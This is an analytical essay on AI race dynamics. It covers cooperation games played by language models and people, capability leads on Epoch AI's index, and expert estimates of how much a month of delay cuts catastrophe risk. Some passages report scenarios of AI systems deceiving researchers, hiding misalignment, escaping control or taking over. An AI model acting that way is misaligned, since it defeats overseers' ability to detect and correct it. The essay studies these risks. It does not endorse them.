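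*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had five models play Milinski's game at 11 levels of risk. Four of them gave about €20 of their €40 (the game used abstract units) whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving brought no benefit. When the instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, only GPT-5.6 Luna began to give little at low risk and its full share at high risk. The models' cooperation is therefore poor evidence about how a company with something to gain would behave.

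One result does show how much a single member can matter. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost exactly €120 and never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six players with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the group failed in 19 of 30 games (63 percent). Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with the same partner because they tended to give a little more than necessary.

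### Role-played races

Role-playing games give players many more options than a choice between two buttons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies over several years of AI development. Teams can negotiate, spy on one another, poach researchers and work in secret.

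When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams that agreed to slow down often cheated, and good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to prevent a good ending.

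That last rule is an assumption of the game, so it isn't evidence about AI. The other findings have the same problem, because the facilitators decided how players' actions turned out. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and then wrote the paper from their recollections. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, which made their moves more realistic but may also have led them to expect a race.

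A controlled experiment can change one thing between groups, such as whether players know the threshold, and compare the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no such comparison group, so they cannot tell whether companies raced because of the incentives, the rules, the facilitator or the players' expectations. Their sessions are better evidence of what might happen than of how often or why it would.

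### From the laboratory to AI companies

The groups in these experiments are about as large as the group of leading AI developers, but the stakes are much smaller. Milinski's students could lose at most €40, and in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), a player who kept everything earned $0.50 a round. People might be far more careful if their lives were at risk, or far less careful if they stood to gain billions. The shared-loss games offer no prize for getting ahead, so they probably understate the temptation to race.

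The players in the main experiments were also equals, whereas a leading developer may affect the risk much more than a trailing one. Inequality can change who contributes. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another study of the collective-risk dilemma, reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players give the maximum and three rich players give nothing in the first three rounds. The rich players still gave much less once they could choose. Groups avoided the loss much more often when players could announce their plans, because the rich could then signal that they would make up the difference.

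Players in laboratory experiments can at most talk to each other. They cannot set up an inspectorate, sign an enforceable contract or ask a government to bind everyone, so their failures do not show that companies with those tools would also fail. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If losing that trade would cost a country more than it would save by polluting, the country gains by joining as long as enough others do, even if nobody knows exactly how much pollution the ozone layer can take.

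## How far one developer moves the frontier

The rules of the laboratory games fix how much one player's choice changes the group's risk, but a real developer's effect has to be estimated. The easiest part to estimate is how much sooner the frontier reaches a given level because of that developer. How much each month of acceleration changes the risk is a separate question.

A simple method is to remove one developer's models from the record and see when another company first matched their performance. The result is right only if the other companies would have moved at the same speed without that developer.

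### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI keeps a record that suits this purpose. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming) into a single score. One benchmark alone is little use over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, using a curve of this form:

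expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))),

where e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks, and the slope sets how quickly results improve from there. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and the overlaps between them link old models to new ones.

The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete in METR's tests.

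Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores. They may also publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI discloses that it developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the ranking.

### The lead in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, while the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The lead in time is therefore

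(174 − 169) ÷ 14 points a year = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months.

A different estimate by Epoch AI, of about 15 points a year since April 2024, makes it 4 months.

At the usual pace, a rival starting from 169 would need about four months to catch up, but OpenAI took much less. By November 17, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats them as the top two models on the index. If OpenAI would have released its model on the same day anyway, removing Fable 5.2 would have set the public frontier back by about a week. The estimate therefore ranges from about a week, based on when OpenAI caught up, to about four months, based on the gap when Fable 5.2 was released. The one-week estimate is too low if OpenAI hurried its release because of Anthropic's.

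The effect of a developer's racing depends on what would happen if it slowed down, rather than if it vanished. If Anthropic had stopped at 174 while OpenAI climbed from 169 at 14 points a year, OpenAI would have caught up after 4.3 months, leaving the frontier 4.3 months behind schedule. If Anthropic had instead continued at half speed, OpenAI would have taken 8.6 months to catch up, and the frontier would still have ended up 4.3 months behind. As long as its rivals keep their pace, a leader cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead, however much it slows down.

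A five-point difference is probably more than measurement error. Under Epoch AI's current method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1, which scored about three points less. But revisions to the scores can still change the result. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than its later score, a difference equivalent to two and a half months. Fable 5.1 also gained about two points between the two sets of figures, so the gap between the models changed less than their scores did.

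The more awkward problem is that different tests have different leaders. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On November 26, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark whose tasks include cybersecurity, biology and AI research. A week later, Fable 5.2 led an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A catastrophe would presumably depend on particular dangerous capabilities, and the company that leads on average may not lead on those.

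### Earlier leaders

One week in November could be a fluke, so the table covers earlier models. Except in the last row, it uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show how long another company took to match a record-setting model.

| Record-setting model | Developer | Release | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
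| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | About 8 |

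Some of these figures depend on tiny differences in score. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Counting that as a match would cut OpenAI's lead from seven months to less than three.

Epoch AI calculates that models taking the top spot after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. The median understates how far ahead a company can be, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. Its o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but it took another company 130 days to match o1-mini.

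None of Anthropic's models led the index between September 2024 and June 2026, so removing the company from those 21 months leaves the public frontier unchanged. On this evidence, Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier was zero during that period and then became positive. A developer's marginal contribution can change considerably within a few months, so a figure from one year is a poor guide to the next.

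### How quickly rivals catch up

The best-known case of catching up began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed that the approach worked but kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview. By then OpenAI had o1, which scored 142.7, so DeepSeek had passed o1-preview but had not reached the frontier.

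OpenAI clearly supplied evidence that this kind of training was worth a large investment, but the 130 days don't show how much DeepSeek copied. Other companies were already experimenting with similar training, and DeepSeek might have produced something like R1 without OpenAI.

A rival can also match a developer's score more easily than its rate of progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the same change in training caused both accelerations, a year apart. If so, a rich and capable rival took a year to get the full benefit of a method that everybody knew about. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI in research.

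DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Raschka measures how far such open-weight models trail the best public closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, because it had not improved in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

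These figures probably understate the real lags. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. The measured lag also depends on the index. Raschka estimates that the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch, but Epoch AI's scores imply more than four months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whatever its scores. They think more highly of Kimi K3 and of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable.

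The lag may be longer for dangerous skills, but its consequences are clearer. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox in an offline test, without human help and for about $1,000 each. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A capability that one careful company reaches first may therefore be available to everyone within about half a year.

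Rivals catch up in several ways besides reading papers. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This passes on some of the stronger model's skill without revealing how its developer produced it. The follower needs access to the answers, so distillation spreads only the skills of models that a company has released.

Followers also need less computing power to match the leader the longer they wait. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower four months behind needs about 55 percent of the computing power the leader used to reach the same level, and one six months behind needs about 41 percent.

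Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change companies. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, the researcher Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo in favor of building larger language models. DeepMind gave the idea more resources only after OpenAI released GPT-3 the next year. Anthropic is a larger example. Former OpenAI researchers founded it, and it was the first company to beat GPT-4.

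### When the contribution is larger than the lead

Because rivals copy each other, a developer's lead can badly understate how far it moves the frontier. Suppose a leader discovers a method that its rivals would have found on their own 12 months later. Once they see that it works, they copy it and catch up in 4 months. The lead lasts only 4 months, but without the leader the frontier would have reached that level 12 months later. Faster copying would have shortened the lead without reducing the leader's contribution.

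By copying, the rivals also get the method eight months sooner than they would have found it themselves. That adds to the danger if any one developer's system can cause a catastrophe, and it lets all of them start on the next advance earlier.

Reasoning models show how such a contribution can outlast a lead. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If OpenAI's success brought the change forward by six months for the whole industry, the frontier gained 7 points in that time instead of 3, and it has been 4 points higher ever since. At 14 points a year, this is an advance of 3.4 months, which remains even when OpenAI is no longer ahead. Epoch AI's other estimate, of about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after it, gives an advance of 2.8 months. The six months is an assumption, and the true figure could be a few weeks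 if several companies were about to make the same discovery.

A developer's lead can also overstate its contribution. If the leader hired researchers who would have made the discovery elsewhere, or bought chips that a rival would have used, part of its lead comes from holding others back. A long lead is good evidence of a large contribution only if rivals had what they needed to do the same work.

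### What happens before release

Public scores date a model from its release, which may come long after the developer has built it. Epoch AI's records give December 20, 2024 as the publication date for o3 and April 16, 2025 as its release date. OpenAI therefore had some version of the model at least 117 days before the table above counts it, which is nearly as long as the lead calculated for Fable 5.2. Two companies with equal public scores could be months apart internally, and a company that seems to be ahead may simply release its models sooner.

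The date a model is available internally matters more for the frontier effect than its release date, since a model can speed up research or escape control before any customer uses it. Spillovers depend more on release, because rivals need access to a model to distill it. A developer that delayed its releases but not its research would look slower and pass less on to rivals, but the true frontier would move as fast as before.

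Public rankings can also miss capabilities that speed up research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, above all in coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Second Thoughts considers these agents the tool driving faster AI research. OpenAI and Google held the top of Epoch AI's index throughout that time. If the insiders were right, the finding that Anthropic added nothing to the frontier in those months understates how far Anthropic moved it.

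AI-assisted research could in principle turn a short lead into a long one, but the leads in the table have not grown. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was within a few points of them at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 then scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

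Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

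Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind, or AI may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed. The October account is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers.

Other internal data also point to a modest effect. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate, with the length that benchmark scores suggest. The benchmark-based length is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so a five-point lead on the index may help a company build its next model much less than the score implies.

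### Has Anthropic shortened timelines?

The argument over one developer's effect is sharpest for Anthropic, because its founders said they were putting safety first. In this section, "timelines" means the time left until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Critics start with what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI before they formed the company. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to grow more gradually. In January 2020, he and several other future Anthropic founders published research on how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Hao concludes that no company besides OpenAI, not even Google, spent without restraint on this approach until ChatGPT launched. The critics infer that without Amodei's group the whole field would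 have moved more slowly, perhaps by years.

They also argue that Anthropic speeds up its rivals today. OpenAI has only two or three serious competitors, so each one adds to the pressure to release models quickly and test them less. A company that talks openly about using AI to automate AI research may draw more companies and governments into the race.

Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would still have been at the frontier without Anthropic, and would perhaps have been less careful with no safety-minded competitor. Anthropic also seems to have revealed little about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had made the idea public. Even some critics who think Anthropic's founding brought dangerous AI closer believe its present work shortens timelines only a little.

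Much of the dispute arises because critics and defenders are discussing different periods. If the critics are right about GPT-3, a few people had a large effect when hardly anyone else was trying, but Anthropic cannot undo that effect by slowing down now. For the company's more recent conduct, the index supports the defenders up to June 2026, because Anthropic's models were behind the frontier until then, and supports them less since. The index cannot settle the claim about pressure. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived within about a week of Fable 5.2, which could mean that OpenAI hurried or that the two companies' schedules happened to coincide.

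The disagreement grows when several developers are removed together. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the best model in Epoch AI's scores in mid-July 2026 was Kimi K3, with 157.3 points. The actual frontier was 162.5, so removing all three leaders appears to delay the frontier by only about 4.4 months. Some people who want these companies to stop guess that the delay would be five to ten years, because they believe nearly everyone else follows the three leaders' discoveries. They think Kimi K3 would not have existed in anything like its present form without those discoveries.

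The same dependence explains why removing one company can seem to make little difference, since the followers can still follow the other two. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own exit would barely delay the frontier, even if the three together are responsible for most of its progress.

### The missing comparison

A record of releases can't show what would have happened if a developer had never existed. Deleting Anthropic from a table also deletes its researchers, chips and investors' money, but many of these resources would have gone to other companies. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up that company's work. This would make Anthropic's true contribution smaller than its lead. Its discoveries and the pressure it puts on rivals would make the contribution larger, and the scores don't show which effect is greater.

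Statisticians usually handle such problems by comparing many similar cases, some with the cause and some without. The AI industry has one history and only a few leading companies, which watch one another constantly. The nearest substitute would be dated internal records showing when and why each company began a line of work. If OpenAI's rivals had fully funded reasoning projects before September 2024, OpenAI brought the change forward only slightly. If they moved staff and chips to the idea only after seeing o1-preview, OpenAI brought it forward by much more than the 130 days DeepSeek took to catch up.

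## Expert estimates of what a month of delay is worth

A developer that brings the frontier forward by a few months adds to the risk only if people would have used those months to make AI safer. No experiment can measure how much safer, so the estimates rest on expert judgment.

### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

OpenAI tried to forecast part of this effect before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes a concern about "acceleration risk", the danger that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. The company recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect concrete indicators of that risk.

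The forecasters predicted that there would be less acceleration if OpenAI delayed GPT-4 by another six months or launched it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly out of concern about acceleration, but it did not wait six more. It also noted that, judging by its recent launches, a quiet launch may do little to reduce acceleration when a new capability is easy for anyone to use. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products.

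OpenAI called its method experimental and published the direction of the predicted effects but not their size. The forecasts also cover only how a launch affects the speed of the field. How much a faster field adds to the risk of catastrophe is a separate judgment, and most estimates of it are recent.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend). He does not say how large the reduction would be, but he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If two years of delay halved a 20 percent risk, each year would be worth 5 percentage points. Each year would be worth 2.5 points if two years halved a 10 percent risk, and 12.5 points if one year halved a 25 percent risk.

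By November, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, saying that very small risk would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

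The two positions are closer than they look, because it is easier to reduce a risk greatly than to make it very small. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and halves with every two years of delay. It falls to 10 percent after two years but takes almost nine years to reach 1 percent. The first year of delay removes about 6 percentage points, and the ninth removes less than half a point. On these assumptions, a month of delay reduces risk most when developers would otherwise leave little time for safety work.

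The longest delay that anyone has worked out in detail is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations from July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarizes the five plans it compares:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
- Plan B: the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
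- Plan C: the leader uses up its lead.
- Plan D: everyone races.
- Plan S: everyone stops.

The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down unilaterally, so Plan C would probably not provide much time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people. If that means a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the ten-year delay is worth 35 percentage points, or 3.5 points a year. If it means 80 percent, each year is worth 6.5 points.

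Those figures probably overstate the benefit of time, because Plan A would also make developers publish their research and let governments check each other's data centres. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks this transparency and verification would help a lot even if the rest of the plan were done badly. The subtraction is also rough because AIs could turn on people without causing a total catastrophe.

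### Postponing a catastrophe and preventing one

A high yearly risk does not by itself make a year of delay valuable. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within one year and a chance near 50 percent within three if developers fail to act. Those estimates imply a risk of about 25 percent in each of the second and third years.

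If everything happened a month later, the three-year figure would fall by about 1.2 points, but only because a takeover due in the 36th month would come in the 37th. The delay would not have prevented any catastrophe. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats progress in making AI safe and the ability to restrain AI development as separate factors. A delay lowers the eventual risk only if people use the extra time to do safety work or improve safeguards.

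### From months to percentage points

Let the slope be the number of percentage points by which one year of delay reduces the total risk. Then

frontier effect = months brought forward × slope ÷ 12.

A slope of 5 points is a reasonable illustration because it lies within the ranges derived from both Amodei's and Kokotajlo's statements. At that slope, a developer that brings the frontier forward by zero to four months adds zero to 1.7 points of risk. Four months is the highest estimate of Anthropic's lead in November 2026. The table shows the results if the slope is twice as steep or close to zero.

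| Frontier brought forward by | Slope of 0.5 points a year | Slope of 5 points a year | Slope of 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One week | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One month | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Four months | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

All these figures are below the 5-point threshold in the first section's trillion-dollar example, so a developer that counted only its own value as a loss would race in every case. A four-month advance would reach the threshold only if the slope were at least 15 points a year.

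If society's only gain were the developer's own prize, the answer would depend just as little on the slope. The social threshold in that example was about 0.00006 points. With a slope of 5 points a year, bringing the frontier forward by six minutes would cross that threshold. With a slope of 0.5 points a year, bringing it forward by about an hour would.

The slope matters much more once the benefits of earlier AI count too. Under Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives, with a 20 percent risk and a realistic death rate, a year's delay benefits people alive today if it cuts the risk by a little over half a percentage point. A slope of 5 points per year is well above that threshold, while a slope of 0.5 is just below it.

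A developer that slows down for a month does not necessarily delay the frontier by a month. According to Lifland's modelling, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. At 5 points a year, that delay is worth 0.03 or 0.04 points. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would have a much larger effect if the developer kept doing this throughout the period when AI takes over that research. In Lifland's modelling, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would then arrive about four weeks later, which is worth 0.4 points. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months, which is worth 1.5 to 2.1 points.

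### Why some months are worth more than others

Safety researchers may learn more in a month late in development than in a month early on. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do both, so researchers can study their misbehavior directly.

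If Amodei is right, a company that sped up the field in 2020 did less harm per month of acceleration than one that speeds it up now. The argument is convenient for him, since he co-led the team that built GPT-3. The argument also applies mainly to research on the models themselves. Legislators and the public need time too, and they could have used the earlier years without access to an advanced model.

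Kokotajlo also gives reasons to think that months late in AI development are worth more. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a vast number of fast AI researchers could do so in a few years, if those AIs were themselves aligned. The most valuable months would then fall between the arrival of such AI researchers and that of superintelligence. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. Jurkovic concludes that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during that acceleration, avoiding catastrophe will often depend on a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.

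Progress may also come in large steps. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. One extra month might then achieve nothing, or it might be enough to complete a vital fix. Suppose that a fix would cut the risk by 25 points and is equally likely to take any length of time up to five years. Each extra month then has a 1-in-60 chance of completing it, so it is worth about 0.4 points on average, or 5 points a year.

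Researchers also need to be able to tell whether a fix has worked. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so researchers could spend the extra time without discovering the problem.

Some people think a month of delay would barely reduce the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers. He thinks a slowdown would help mainly by persuading leaders to stop altogether. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi also quotes, does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, so he would presumably see much less risk for a delay to remove. A month of delay would reduce risk substantially only in the view of people who think the danger is large and that more research would reduce it.

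Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests many researchers see some value in delay, but the result does not measure how many percentage points of risk they think a year of delay would remove.

Some of the time gained may be lost later. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, and Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow down collapsed, developers might resume racing with 10 or even 100 times as much. They would then move faster through the final stage, when time may be most valuable. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the newer data centres if the agreement breaks down.

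Delay by a single developer can even raise total risk. If a year of delay cuts risk by 5 percentage points, a leader that delays by four months prevents 1.7 points of risk. If a less careful rival then takes the lead and adds 2 points, total risk rises by 0.3 points. But rivals that copy the leader would slow down too. Kokotajlo argues, for example, that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

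### How much weight the estimates can bear

Some of these forecasters have predicted AI's progress well. According to thezvi, Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 ranking of AI forecasters. Thezvi also calls *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, remarkably accurate so far. Jurkovic cites an estimate by Greenblatt that AI was already speeding up AI research in November 2026 as much as Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted for about March 2027.

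Those successes concern when AI gains new abilities. Predicting how a year of delay would change the risk also requires knowing how hard alignment is and how well developers would use the time, so a good record on timing is only weak evidence of skill at predicting the effect of delay. Nobody can build a record on the effect of delay either, because history will include only one amount of delay. Neither a catastrophe nor its absence would prove a 15 percent estimate under Plan A wrong.

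Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt wrote *AI 2040* together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had worked separately. Amodei runs a company whose strategy makes sense only if careful developers can make the risk manageable, which may influence his estimate. These estimates are a reason to think that delay late in development probably has some value, but they cannot show whether a year is worth 2 points or 10.

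Forecasters could build a more useful record by predicting the steps in between, such as how soon rivals will match a new model or how long researchers will take to fix a known alignment failure. OpenAI's forecasters similarly predicted concrete indicators of acceleration in 2023, but OpenAI could check only the predictions for the launch it chose, because the quieter launch six months later never took place.

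## What developers' policies and conduct show

A developer deciding whether to hold back has to act on its own uncertain estimate of what a month of delay is worth. Developers' safety policies describe what they would do if a rival took bigger risks, and in the second half of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work. These policies and decisions are evidence of how developers treat the risk that their own racing adds.

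### Rules for dealing with a careless rival

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when rivals already pose a similar risk. The best-known one is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, which it revised in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In announcing the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and make no change that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new laws in California and Europe, but OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework*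 the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic had a similar rule in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that the "incremental increase in risk" from its models would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

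Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, included a comparison with rivals in its strictest rule rather than in a separate clause. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Read literally, this rule would not apply to the second of two equally dangerous models, because neither would be unique.

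| Policy | What triggers the exception | What the developer may then do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relax its own safeguards | Confirm and announce the change, stay safer than the rival, add no meaningful risk |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Relax its own safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk and press for regulation |
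| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Leave out some of its own | No specific conditions |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model is not the only way to carry out the catastrophic scenario | Continue developing it | A separate rule against releasing models that help significantly |

California's SB 53 would not necessarily prevent a developer from relaxing its safeguards under a clause in its published plan, because the developer would still be following the plan.

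### When matching a rival adds risk

Whether a marginal-risk clause is harmless depends on how the risks from different developers combine. Suppose a careless rival poses a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful developer poses a 1 percent risk with full safeguards and would pose 4 percent if it relaxed them, still less than the rival. If only the most dangerous system matters, the total risk is 5 percent either way. If any system can cause the catastrophe and the risks are independent, relaxing the safeguards raises the total from 5.95 to 8.8 percent.

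If developers' risks are independent, a developer in OpenAI's position could keep its promise to stay safer than its rival and still break its promise not to add meaningful risk. The second promise is therefore more important, but it is much harder to check. Outsiders can check the first by comparing the two companies' safeguards, but the second depends on how developers' risks add up, and nobody knows the right way to combine them.

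The total risk grows faster when several developers use the same clause. With one careless developer at 5 percent and four careful ones at 1 percent, the independent rule gives a total of 8.7 percent. If all four relax to 4 percent, the total rises to 19.3 percent, although each one's decision adds less than 3 points. The requirement to stay safer than the rival keeps standards from falling indefinitely, because the least careful developer can't cite a riskier rival. But the other developers may still become almost as risky as that one.

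Developers can reply that if the risk depends only on the most dangerous system, a careful developer that refuses to weaken its safeguards to match a rival does not reduce the risk and may lose customers. Losing them could leave it with less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards and legislation. On this view, the developer does more good by staying competitive and arguing for rules that bind everyone.

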